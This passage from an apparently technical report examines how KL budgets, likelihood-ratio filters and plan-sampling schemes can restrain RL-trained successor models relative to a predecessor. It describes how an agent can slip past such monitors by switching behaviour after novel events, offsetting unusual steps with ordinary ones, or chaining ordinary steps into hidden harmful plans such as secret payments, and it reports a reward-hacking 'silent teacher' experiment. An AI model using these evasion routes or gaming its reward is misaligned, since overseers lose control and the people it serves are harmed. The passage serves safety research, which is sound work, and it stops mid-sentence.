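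The runs on the five bridge questions that only the RL agent solved are the most informative. In all five, the base model's first search was plausible and returned a paragraph containing the name it needed. The base model then rephrased the first question, wrote a second query that was too specific, or picked out the wrong name. The RL agent began with a nearly identical search, then copied the name from the paragraph and searched for it. Each of these steps is ordinary for the base model, but it did not combine them in the right way.

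A hypothetical example shows how little each step would need to change. Suppose that after the first search the base model picks the right name one time in 20, then writes a working query one time in 5, then reads the answer correctly one time in 4. It succeeds on average once in 400 attempts and has an 85% chance of failing all 64 attempts. If training raises each probability to one half, the agent succeeds one time in 8. A step filter with a threshold of 0.04 would have allowed every step, and the log-likelihood ratio for the successful route is only 3.9 nats. A change of this size would fit within the divergence from the base model that Zhai and colleagues estimated during training, which was about 4 to 15 nats per trajectory.

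They also ran three quantitative tests, which are less convincing:

- Under the base model, the RL agent's search queries had an average surprisal of 0.73 nats per token, and its reasoning and answers 1.12 nats. Zhai and colleagues infer that the novelty lies in how the agent combines what it has found. But queries, which often repeat names from the text, may simply be easier to predict. The imitation agent's text shows nearly the same gap, at 1.00 against 1.37 nats.
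- In 64 attempts at a bridge question, the base model used 40 different sequences of queries on average, the RL agent 46 and the imitation agent 15. This is good evidence that imitation narrowed the agent's searching and RL did not. About 84% of the RL agent's sequences never occurred in the base model's attempts, but a second batch from the base model might also contain many new ones.
- They gave one model's search results to the other and asked for an answer. The four combinations scored between 13.0% and 14.8%, a difference of one or two correct answers, so this test can't tell whether the gain comes from searching or from reading.

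Experiments designed to study composition support the idea more firmly. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins mathematics problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 73.7% of chains of three, against 46.4% when trained on the original problems. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), RL on single insertions or deletions helped little or not at all on tasks that mix the two, while RL on mixed sequences clearly helped, because the model had to learn to switch between skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that a model also needs to learn the separate skills first. A small Llama model that learned them and was then trained by RL on combinations scored 36.9% on the paper's zero-shot test of generalisation, against 10.5% for one that only imitated solutions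 to combined tasks.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a problem with no correct attempt offers no successful reasoning to reinforce. RL would therefore favour combination over invention, since a wholly new technique may never occur during training, whereas a rare combination of familiar steps occasionally will. Training can also proceed in stages. Once the agent usually copies the right name, a good second query leads to a reward more often, so training can reinforce the query too. This way, an agent may arrive at plans too rare for anyone to find by sampling its base model.

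### Solving more problems and doing more harm

None of these experiments measured harm. A correct answer to a bridge question is what the user wanted, and an agent that can only look up paragraphs can do little damage. The base model missed those answers through lack of skill, whereas a predecessor in the accounts office might never set up secret payments because it has learned not to deceive people. These experiments don't show that training would overcome this as easily as it corrects a badly worded query. Harmful plans may depend on the same skill in combining steps, but whether an agent uses the skill for them depends on what its training rewards.

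Even if Yue and colleagues were right that training added nothing new, the successor could still do harm far more often than its predecessor. Suppose the predecessor makes an improper payment once in 10,000 runs and the successor makes one in every run. With enough attempts, pass@k would be the same for both, and a researcher would report no new capability, although the harm had become 10,000 times as frequent. Pass@k also requires somebody to specify the result in advance and write a check for it, so it can't count a result that nobody foresaw.

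## A theorem and an experiment on limiting the whole episode

A limit on the whole run doesn't require anyone to foresee the harm. When improper payments go from one run in 10,000 to every run, as in the last example, the KL divergence between the two models is at least $\ln 10{,}000$, about 9.2 nats, whatever steps lead to the payment. A KL budget of 9 nats for the whole run would rule out that change.

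Cohen and colleagues studied budgets of this kind in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, published at the 2025 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Their budget covers everything the agent does from some point on, and it must hold whatever observations the environment returns. They found that an agent can stay within such a budget and still behave as no trusted person would, because of a weakness in the model from which the budget measures distance.

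### An imitator that is almost right

The theory starts with a demonstrator, such as a group of people, whom the developer trusts to avoid certain outcomes. Nobody can write down the probabilities of those people's actions, so the developer trains an imitator on records of what they did and measures the budget relative to the imitator. A language model trained to predict human text is roughly this kind of imitator.

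Suppose the demonstrators are clerks who, in the 20-step task from earlier, take option B a tenth of the time. The office is about to change banks, which has never happened in the records. The imitator gives 99.9% weight to the rule that the clerks will carry on as before, and 0.1% to a rule that they will take B every time once the bank has changed. The records contain no evidence against the second rule, because both rules make the same predictions up to the change.

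The clerks will in fact carry on as before. The table shows two KL divergences for a successor that always takes B after the change, one from the clerks and one from the imitator.

| Number of Bs in a row | Measured from the clerks | Measured from the imitator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 nats | 2.3 nats |
| 3 | 6.9 nats | 6.2 nats |
| 5 | 11.5 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 20 | 46.1 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 200 | 460.5 nats | 6.9 nats |

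After three Bs, the two rules explain the history about equally well, and after five, the imitator predicts B with near certainty. From then on, the successor can keep taking B while adding almost nothing to its total divergence from the imitator.

This is an excellent imitator by the usual standard, because the clerks' divergence from it, which training keeps small, is at most 0.001 nats. That ensures that the imitator gives enough probability to what the clerks do, but not that it gives very little to what they would never do. Cohen and colleagues prove that the successor and the clerks can both be as close to the imitator as one likes while the successor's divergence from the clerks is infinite.

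### A fixed cost for any number of steps

The example assumed a convenient second rule. Theorem 1 shows that an ideally open-minded imitator always contains one. The imitator in the theorem uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length. The argument goes like this:

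1. Pick an event $E$ that has never happened, such as the first payment through the new bank.
2. For every program in the mixture there is a twin that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens. After that, it predicts that the demonstrator will pursue the highest reward.
3. Each twin has predicted the records exactly as well as its original, so no data from before $E$ can reduce its weight relative to the original's. The twin only starts with less weight because its program is longer by up to $\Delta$ bits.
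4. When $E$ happens, the twins together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.

The log-likelihood ratio can therefore never exceed $\Delta \ln 2$ nats, however long the run continues. For any target $v$ below the best expected reward, there is a policy $\pi$ that beats the target while its divergence from the imitator $\xi$ satisfies

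$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) \;<\; \ln 2 \cdot \big[\, K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d \,\big].$$

The printed theorem divides by $\log 2$ instead of multiplying by it, which gives a looser bound than the proof supports. $K$ stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, and the four terms are:

- $K(U)$ is for the rule that scores a run. "Add up the rewards" is a very short program.
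- $K(E)$ is for recognising the event.
- $K(v\,\xi(h))$ is for one number, the target multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history $h$ so far. The search for a good policy needs it in order to know when to stop. Since the target can be anything below the optimum, one can round this number to something with a short description. For a history with a surprisal of a million bits, about 36 bits plus a constant would bring the target within 1% of the optimum.
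- $d$ is a constant for the remaining code, which contains a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditions.

If the terms added up to 60 bits, a budget of 42 nats would be enough for a hundred steps or for a million. The agent can also copy the imitator until $E$ happens. Copying uses none of the budget, so by the KL chain rule the agent still has all of it when $E$ happens.

A short program can produce very sophisticated behaviour. The instruction "try every plan and carry out the best one" takes few words to write, although running it would take an impossible amount of computation. So an imitator that favours simple explanations can't give negligible weight to a highly capable optimiser.

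The theorem alone doesn't show that the resulting policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues add the premise that the reward is flawed and that nearly maximal reward is therefore dangerous. For example, an agent might secure such reward permanently by taking control of the system that issues it. The theorem also doesn't show that a budget below the bound is safe, because it gives only an upper limit on the budget the switch needs.

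Replacing the KL budget with a density-ratio cap doesn't avoid the problem. The proof bounds the ratio for every sequence of actions, so a cap of $N = 2^{\Delta}$ would permit the same switch. Total variation distance, the largest difference between two policies' probabilities for any event, is even worse. Under a limit of 0.01, an agent may carry out a plan with 1% probability even if the demonstrator never would, whereas a finite KL budget keeps an action's probability at zero if it started there. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the imitation is perfect.

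### Why more data helps so slowly

The bound contains no term for the amount of training data. More data helps only because it includes more of the simple events, so the next new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time in your second month of life. The recent one probably needs a longer description, but not enormously longer.

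They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For instance, the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps eventually exceeds it. The proof requires only a clock, because every time step is new when it arrives and some very late steps, such as step $10^{100}$, have very short descriptions.

However, this result covers all future time, and a particular agent may never reach the next simple number. If it starts after a million steps of data and runs for another 10,000, none of those steps will have a number as easy to describe as one million. The practical argument depends more on ordinary novelty, such as a new bank, manager or software version. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions absent from even enormous datasets.

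### The silent teacher

To test whether anything similar happens with real models, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, wrote the student's lines. A second model, DistilBERT, rated the mood of each reply from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

They also used Mixtral as the imitator from which they measured the budget. The agent was small, with a single trained layer that read Mixtral's internal activations and adjusted its probabilities for the teacher's next token.

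They first tried the usual constant penalty per token. It made no difference once the agent had found a rewarding enough strategy. When they raised it enough to matter, the agent learned nothing. So they built the limit into the agent. At each token, the network set what fraction of the remaining budget to use, and the software mixed its probabilities with Mixtral's to match that amount. The software then deducted the log-likelihood ratio of the token actually chosen from the budget. The total budget was 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

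With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. Mixtral then usually had the student say nothing too, and DistilBERT rated the empty reply as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. Each reply was rewarded separately, so shorter exchanges left room for more rewards. The first few silences used much of the agent's budget, but after that silence was the obvious continuation and used little more. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges, which likewise used almost none of the budget after the initial switch. With 10 nats, the budget was too small to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but the agent still used nearly all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

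GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the agent named first, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3 ± 4.1 | 29.0 ± 5.1 |
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3 ± 3.6 | 4.0 ± 2.2 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7 ± 4.3 | 14.3 ± 4.0 |

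These figures come from only a few training runs, all on a single task. There were three runs with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, but the researchers discarded one of the four because its agent earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it is reasonable if the question is what an effective optimiser does with 10 nats, but it leaves three runs at each budget.

Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that the silent agent was probably more than 10 nats from the human text Mixtral had learned from, although it was within 10 nats of Mixtral. An agent that always behaves in some way can be within 10 nats of human text only if at least one human conversation in $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, goes that way. They find it implausible that in so many conversations a teacher would repeatedly say nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you."

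Nobody counted such conversations. The figure of 22,000 also assumes that the agent always shows the pattern. If the pattern appeared in only half its episodes, the conclusion would hold only if fewer than about one human conversation in two billion showed it. The 10-nat agent was only moderately successful at staying silent, so the estimate is less secure than it looks.

The researchers then retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. This halved the average budget per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. More of the conversation now came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider total KL divergence instead of divergence per token.

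The experiment supports part of the theory. A reward-seeking agent found a simple behaviour, silence, that its base model did not treat as very unlikely, and kept it up without departing much from the base model. Because silence is so simple, the experiment didn't show that an imitator would follow an elaborate reward-maximising plan as readily, and the researchers say they did not verify this part of the argument. The agent also didn't have to wait for an unprecedented event.

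### What the budget guarantees about a predecessor

When the predecessor is the standard, the budget works as intended, because the software can compute the predecessor's probabilities exactly and doesn't have to estimate a hidden demonstrator's. A successor with a budget of 10 nats can bring about a result in every run only if the predecessor would bring it about in at least one run in 22,000. Someone content with anything Mixtral might do would accept the silent teacher, because Mixtral might have stayed silent too.

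The inference from the predecessor's record to its behaviour elsewhere fails. Even a long record rules out less than it seems to. If the predecessor made no improper payment in a million runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about three in a million, which corresponds to 12.7 nats. With a budget larger than this, the successor could make an improper payment every time without contradicting anything in the record.

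The record also doesn't cover the accounts office's first day with the new bank. The predecessor's probabilities that day come from whatever it learned in training about similar-looking cases. It might give a 5% chance to releasing all the waiting payments without the usual checks. Nobody has seen it do this, because the situation has never arisen. Releasing them would add only 3 nats to the successor's divergence from the predecessor, and if the predecessor then treats unchecked payments as the way this office works, the next hundred would add very little. Drift can create the same opportunity without a new bank.

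A weaker predecessor has one advantage over the ideal imitator, though. After the successor switches to a new behaviour, it stops using up its budget only if the imitator can predict what comes next. Mixtral could easily predict another silence. In the task with 50 switches, a predecessor that doesn't know the combination can't learn it from the first 20 settings, so the successor uses 0.69 nats of its budget on each of the other 30 as well. The theorem's imitator can carry out any computation, including the search for the best plan, but a real predecessor can't. A budget will therefore probably be better at restraining plans that the predecessor can't understand than crude patterns that it can continue, such as a standing habit of skipping a check or, once the order exists, the monthly payments in the accounts office.

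### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a more pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator ranks candidate models of the demonstrator, each weighted by how well it fits the data. A candidate stays in the top set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any candidate in the set assigns.

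Suppose three candidates remain when the first payment through the new bank comes up. They give probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 to paying, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 to querying the invoice, and 0.1 each to putting it aside. The lowest values for the three actions are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.5. The system asks a person to choose with the remaining probability of 0.5. In a familiar situation the candidates would nearly agree, so the system would seldom ask.

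The guarantee depends on the true model of the demonstrator, $\mu$, staying in the top set. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the weight that $\mu$ had at the start, this holds at every step with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. The pessimistic imitator $\nu_\alpha$ then never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, so for any policy $\pi$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_\alpha) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu).$$

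Any policy within budget when measured from the imitator is also within budget when measured from the demonstrator. In the example with the clerks, their true rule would be in the set, B would never get a probability above 0.1, and 20 Bs would count for at least 46.1 nats against the budget. The rule that predicts only Bs could no longer lower that total. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as a move from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

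Cohen, Hutter and Nanda demonstrated the imitator in a simulated travel agency, where it learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients. It started with 531,441 candidate models of the human agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times, or on about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left.

The proven bounds are far weaker than this performance. One theorem shows that the cubed probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. For the travel agency, the formula limits this sum to about $2 \times 10^{50}$, although the sum over 32,768 steps could never exceed 32,768. A finite sum also doesn't mean that the questions end. A probability of asking that falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$ satisfies the theorem and produces about 2,000 questions in the first million steps. Another theorem shows that events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator stay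 unlikely under the imitator. At the travel agency's settings, it gives no guarantee unless the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about $e^{-6 \times 10^{19}}$. The authors call the dependence on $\alpha$ unfortunate and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

The approach also requires the true demonstrator to be among the candidates, which is rarely realistic when the demonstrators are people. Choosing $\alpha$ requires an estimate of how much weight the true demonstrator had at the start. A smaller $\alpha$ is safer but makes the agent ask more questions. If the candidates disagree completely, every action gets a probability of zero and no policy can stay within any budget, so the agent must be allowed to stop.

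Above all, nobody knows how to build a practical version for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues could not test their own repair. They say an ensemble of models may be a step in the right direction, but they hesitate to recommend one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. A developer might take the lowest probability that any of several older models gives to each step. But if those models all learned from much the same text, they may make the same mistake about the new bank.

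### Later work on caution in new situations

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a procedure that also relies on several models. It draws an answer from one of $k$ models at random. The chance of accepting that answer is the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all $k$ probabilities. If three models give an answer probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.001, the procedure accepts it about 75% of the time with $s = 2$, but only 0.5% of the time with $s = 1$. After a set number of rejections, it gives no answer. The procedure needs only samples and probabilities, but the developer has to decide how many models to count as safe.

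*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the reward instead. Policies trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but the policy trained on the pessimistic reward did better without the penalty. If errors in the reward are the only reason for staying close to a base model, correcting the reward may preserve more capability than keeping the policy close. It wouldn't replace a predecessor limit meant to guard against harms that nobody thought to include in the reward.

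*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) directly addresses the opportunity that Theorem 1 identifies. Its agent has one or more trusted mentors, which may be people or other AI systems. The agent's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for a reward as low as $-L$, where $L$ is very large. After a long period of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. When its expected reward falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

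They prove that if $L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$, where $C$ is a constant, the optimising part of the agent is never the first to bring about $E$. A KL budget measured from an ideal imitator is weakest against simple new events, but here those events trigger the handover. $E$ can also be a combination of ordinary steps, such as those in the accounts office. Nobody has to write the description down, so the guarantee would cover a compositional escape as long as some short description of it exists and the mentors never do it themselves. But each extra bit in the description doubles the required $L$. Ignoring the constant, a 20-bit description requires an $L$ of about a million, and a 40-bit one about a trillion.

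The agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor or better, and the share of time in which mentors act falls slowly towards zero. On the theorem's schedule, with future rewards discounted by 1% per step, mentors would still act about 70% of the time around the millionth step. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent is not computable, and that it might build another agent without the same restraint, which a mentor might then be unable to stop.

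Both proposals limit how much better the agent can become. The handcuffed agent avoids good new events as well as bad ones, so it can't be the first to reach a simply described result that its mentors can't reach. Cohen and colleagues say their own repair could lead to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but not to the best possible performance.

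## Filters that judge whole plans, and what they cost

Nobody can yet build a pessimistic imitator for a large language model, so a developer who wants to limit whole plans has to work with the predecessor as it is. The developer can add up the surprisals of all the steps, or track how much more probable the run is under the successor than under the predecessor. The developer can also choose among complete plans that the predecessor has written, or judge only the run's result or a summary of the run. These methods give very different guarantees, and the strictest ones also limit how useful the successor can be.

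### Total surprisal, adjusted for length

The simplest method is to add up the surprisal of every step and stop the run when the total is unusually high for its length. To learn what is usual, the developer scores many of the predecessor's own runs and records the average and spread of the totals at each length.

In the 20-step task from earlier, where the predecessor takes option A 90% of the time and option B 10%, a step has an average surprisal of 0.325 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.66. If the steps are independent, a run of $n$ steps has an average total of $0.325n$ and a standard deviation of $0.66\sqrt{n}$. A limit three standard deviations above the average is

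$$0.325\,n + 1.98\sqrt{n},$$

and the predecessor exceeds it in only about 0.1% of long runs.

Suppose the successor takes B in 14.6% of steps instead of 10%, which adds 0.1 nats per step.

| Steps in the run | Extra surprisal from the shift | Three standard deviations | Three standard deviations, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 nats | 8.9 nats | 0.44 nats |
| 100 | 10 nats | 19.8 nats | 0.20 nats |
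| 390 | 39 nats | 39 nats | 0.10 nats |
| 2,000 | 200 nats | 88.5 nats | 0.04 nats |

The shift becomes detectable after about 390 steps, and by then the successor has taken B about 57 times instead of 39. In a shorter run, the extra surprisal is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

The last column shows why a developer shouldn't use a single limit on the average surprisal per step. That limit would have to be loose enough for short runs, say 0.44 nats above normal. Over 2,000 steps it would allow 885 extra nats, ten times what ordinary variation explains. A shift of 0.1 nats per step would never reach the limit. Averages also dilute short bursts. Twenty Bs in a row add about 40 nats to the total, but after 1,000 ordinary steps they raise the average by only 0.04.

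Real steps are not independent, and the predecessor is less predictable on some tasks than on others. If its average surprisal differs between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats per step, a shift of 0.1 nats per step never exceeds one standard deviation, however long the run. The developer then has to calibrate the limit separately for each kind of task, which takes many more runs.

Even a well-calibrated limit misses many plans. It can't detect the successful run in the task with 50 switches, and a successor can also offset unusual steps with very ordinary ones. Nine As offset one B, so a 200-step run with 20 Bs has an ordinary total. There are about $10^{27}$ ways to place those Bs, and the successor can choose one that suits its plan instead of placing them at random as the predecessor does.

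Choices can also receive a high likelihood just because they are predictable. In *mini-psych-agent*, giving language-model agents a memory raised their scores under the model of human choices, mainly because their choices became more predictable rather than more human-like.

The same study explains why one has to score an agent's own runs. The usual alternative is to replay a recorded human session and ask the model what it would do at each point. After each answer, the replay continues from what the human actually did, so the model's odd choices never affect later steps. For the same reason, replaying the predecessor's logs to the successor would hide unlikely plans built from likely steps.

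### The running likelihood ratio

A filter can detect the successor's choice of where to put the Bs if it also uses the successor's probabilities. It updates the log-likelihood ratio of the run after each step, and the system halts before any step that would take the ratio above a limit $b$. Any plan that gets through is at most $e^b$ times as probable as it was under the predecessor. Summing over the plans that lead to a given result gives the same limit for that result, so this filter is a density-ratio cap with $N = e^b$. The successor can't evade the cap by varying the details of its plan, because the sum includes every variant. With $b = 10$, a successor that knows the combination of the 50 switches could set 14 of them before the system halted.

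The filter rarely stops the predecessor's own behaviour. The likelihood ratio always averages 1 over the predecessor's runs, so it can reach $e^b$ in at most one run in $e^b$, or about one in 22,000 for $b = 10$. By Ville's inequality, this holds however long the run is and however often the software checks. A limit on surprisal has no such protection, because every extra check is another chance of a false alarm.

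But the successor is supposed to outperform the predecessor, and doing so raises the ratio. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, successful runs by the trained agent had an average ratio of about 228 nats. A limit of 10 nats would probably have halted nearly all of them, and a limit high enough to let them through would guarantee nothing. Much of that ratio may come from wording and format, so a practical filter would have to ignore differences that don't matter.

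One way to do this is to score only the commands. Fujikawa and colleagues give each model the task, the observations and the past actions, assembled by that model's own software, and leave out the other agent's reasoning, plans and system prompt. In a predecessor filter, this also prevents the successor's reasoning from raising the probability that the predecessor gives to a strange command. The software can still use the probability that the successor gives to its command after reasoning. This makes the filter stricter, because that probability is often close to 1, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

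The limit also has to come from measurements of actual runs, because estimates from shared logs are too inaccurate. When Fujikawa and colleagues compare whole runs in such logs, errors at different steps can reinforce one another, and the error bound grows with the square of the run's length.

### Two models with different tokens

A running ratio requires both models' probabilities for the same text. A developer can't compute it if one of the models is available only through a service that returns finished text. Even if the developer has both sets of probabilities, the models may divide the text into different tokens. For example, one may split a file name into two tokens and the other into five.

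He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, solved this problem in a system that stops a large model from copying books. The large model is Llama 3.1 70B, which has memorised passages from copyrighted novels, and the trusted one is a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, the software mixes the two models' probabilities, $p_r$ for the large model and $p_s$ for the trusted one, as

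$$p^* \propto p_s^{\,\lambda/(1+\lambda)}\; p_r^{\,1/(1+\lambda)},$$

and chooses the smallest $\lambda$ that keeps the KL divergence from the trusted model within the current allowance. Unused allowance carries over to later tokens, and the total can't exceed a fixed budget for the text.

He and colleagues trained the small model with Llama's vocabulary so that the tokens would match. For other pairs of models, they converted both sets of token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte. An English token contains about four bytes. Bytes are the same for every model, so a predecessor from an older generation could serve as the trusted model in the same way.

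The system kept much of the large model's ability. At settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models, about 53% of the claims in the system's short biographies were correct, and its fiction scored 4.02 out of 5 for fluency. The small model alone scored 9% and 3.0. Running the small model alongside the large one added 2.6% to the computation, and generating text took about 1.1 times as long. By the same formula, a predecessor half the successor's size would add about 50% to the computation.

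He and colleagues found that releasing the budget gradually worked better than making all of it available at the start. Their system also started with a smaller budget when the five largest log ratios in the prompt suggested that the prompt was memorised. Using the average over the whole prompt instead gave worse results, because the many ordinary tokens masked the few revealing ones.

### Calibrating a gate to a chosen error rate

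Sun and Cheng (2026), in *LRT-Diffusion*, let accumulated evidence decide which of two predictions a system follows. Their system controls simulated robots with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and turns it into an action over 50 small steps. The model makes two predictions at each step. It learned the background prediction from all the recorded actions and the "good" one only from the best 20%. The gate works like this:

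1. The system starts with a log-likelihood ratio of zero and follows the background prediction.
2. After each step, it adds the log of how much better the good prediction explains the result than the background prediction does.
3. As the total approaches and passes a threshold, the system moves smoothly towards the good prediction.

To set the threshold, Sun and Cheng simulated 3,000 to 5,000 actions, assuming the background prediction was correct, and recorded the final totals. For an error rate of 1%, the threshold is the total that only 1% of these simulations exceeded. The actual error rate stayed close to the target in their tests, but with 5,000 simulations and a 1% target, one can be 95% confident only that the true rate is at most 2.9%. Narrowing that margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.8 million simulations.

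The table compares the gate with the usual method, which pushes each action towards a higher predicted score. It shows the reward and the share of actions that were far from any recorded in similar situations.

| Simulated robot | Reward, gate | Reward, usual method | Unusual actions, gate | Unusual actions, usual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 329 | 363 | 1.8% | 6.3% |
| HalfCheetah | 558 | 598 | 1.1% | 13.1% |

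Both rows use recordings from partly trained robots. With the gate, these two robots earned 7% to 9% less reward and took far fewer unusual actions, although the HalfCheetah rewards varied so much between training runs that the difference in reward there may be due to chance. With one set of walking data, the gate led to both less reward and more unusual actions.

This system accumulates evidence within one action and resets it at the next, so the gate would not detect a plan spread over many actions. The gate also never blocks anything. To limit a successor, a developer would use the same calculation in the opposite direction, carrying the total over from one action to the next and returning control to the predecessor as the total rose.

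### Choosing among the predecessor's plans

A developer can cap the probability of whole plans without computing any probabilities. The predecessor writes $N$ complete plans, the successor picks one, and the system carries it out. As with drawing $N$ answers and keeping the best, no result becomes more than $N$ times as probable as it was under the predecessor. This holds however the successor chooses, even if it picks the harmful plan whenever it sees one. It also holds when the models have different vocabularies or their probabilities are private.

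The drawback is that the predecessor has to write many plans. If it finds a good plan once in 1,000 attempts on average, the chance of getting at least one is 9.5% with 100 attempts, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000. At €0.10 a plan, the 3,000 attempts needed for one reliable answer would cost €300.

The system needs much less compute if the successor writes the plan and the software decides whether to accept it. If $\pi$ and $\rho$ are the plan's probabilities under the successor and the predecessor, the software accepts it with probability $\min(1, N\rho/\pi)$ and otherwise uses a plan from the predecessor. No plan can then become more than $N + 1$ times as probable as it was under the predecessor. If the successor always writes a plan that the predecessor writes once in 1,000 attempts, the software accepts it 10% of the time with $N = 100$. The success rate is about the same as with 100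 drafts from the predecessor, but the system needs at most two drafts. However, the software will almost always reject a good plan if it is worded in a way the predecessor would never use, a problem that doesn't arise when the predecessor writes all the drafts.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this kind of sampling that uses data to set how strict the cap should be. The system caps the ratio of new to old probability at some value $\beta$, then rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. To choose $\beta$, it uses records of what a safe policy did and whether each action broke a constraint. It estimates how often the new policy would break the constraint by weighting each record more heavily if the new policy would take that action more often. Starting from the strictest $\beta$, it loosens the cap as long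 as the estimate stays within the user's tolerance. The estimate includes one imaginary record with the worst possible outcome and the largest possible weight.

Rescaling can undo the clip. In the example above, a clip at 100 lowers the successor's most probable plan to a probability of 0.1, but if the successor hardly ever writes anything else, rescaling brings it back to nearly 1. The risk estimate accounts for this, but $\beta$ itself does not limit how much more probable a plan can become. Falling back on the predecessor's plans instead of rescaling avoids the problem.

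Prinster and colleagues tested the system on a simplified version of protein design, in which a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols. Without the limit, more than 80% of the proposals soon broke the constraint. Moderate limits, which still allowed more than 60% of proposals to break it, held the rate at the chosen level. They also led to slightly better sequences, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

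Limiting rare harms requires far more data. Suppose the rescaled policy makes no plan more than 100 times as probable as before, and the developer tolerates one harmful run in 10,000. The imaginary record can have a weight of 100, while $n$ real records have a total weight of about $n$. For $100/(n+100)$ to fall below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about a million records, all of them harmless. Someone must also be able to recognise harm in those records, which a quantilizer's guarantee doesn't require. Prinster and colleagues add that their guarantee holds on average over situations, not in each one, and may need recalibrating when situations change.

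### Judging a summary or the result

One reader of Cohen and colleagues' paper on KL budgets suggested checking that behaviour looks normal at every scale, from single tokens to a high-level summary. The silent teacher is an obvious case to check this way. Each empty reply was easy to predict after the one before, but a teacher ignoring a student for an entire conversation would look strange in a summary. The reader expected such strange behaviour to have strange summaries but said this would need testing.

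A summary can remove many irrelevant differences. Grouping runs with the same summary never increases the KL divergence between the models and usually lowers it. Two agents that word their commands differently but pay the same invoices to the same suppliers would have identical summaries, so a limit of 10 nats might be realistic for summaries but not for complete transcripts. The guarantee then covers only what the summary records. If summaries list only payments, the limit restricts improper payments but not the deletion of emails.

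How a reviewer judges a plan depends heavily on the level of detail in its summary. The five steps in the accounts office could be correctly summarised as "Handled a new supplier's invoices", which clerks do every week, or as "Set up monthly payments to an unknown company, with one signature and no visible notices", which would alarm anyone. A summary that lists all five steps separately leaves the reviewer judging them one at a time, as the step filter does.

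The successor, the predecessor or ordinary software could write the summary, but each has a drawback. The successor has the most information about what it was trying to do, but it is also the model under suspicion and can leave things out. A weaker predecessor may miss how the steps fit together. Ordinary software can reliably list payments, changed permissions and new mail rules, but someone has to decide in advance what to list. The developer then has to partly define harm, which the predecessor limit was meant to avoid.

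It is also hard to measure how often the predecessor produces a given summary. A sample of 10,000 runs can't distinguish a summary that appears once in a million runs from one that appears once in a billion, because neither is likely to be in the sample. A cautious system would send every new kind of summary to a person, including the welcome ones.

Judging only the result gives the successor the most freedom, because it can use methods the judge would never have considered. For example, a person who could never have found a software fault can often check that it has been fixed. But the successor may have reached a good result by bad methods, such as reading colleagues' private messages to find the fault. If the judge is a person or another model, the guarantee is also limited by the judge's error rate on this particular successor, which may have learned what the judge overlooks.

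### How much each filter allows

Take a harmful event that the predecessor would cause once in a billion runs. How often could a successor cause it under each filter?

A KL budget has to be translated into a probability first. Let $p$ be the event's probability under the predecessor and $q$ its probability under the successor. Sorting all runs into those with the event and those without can't increase the KL divergence, so a budget of $b$ nats requires

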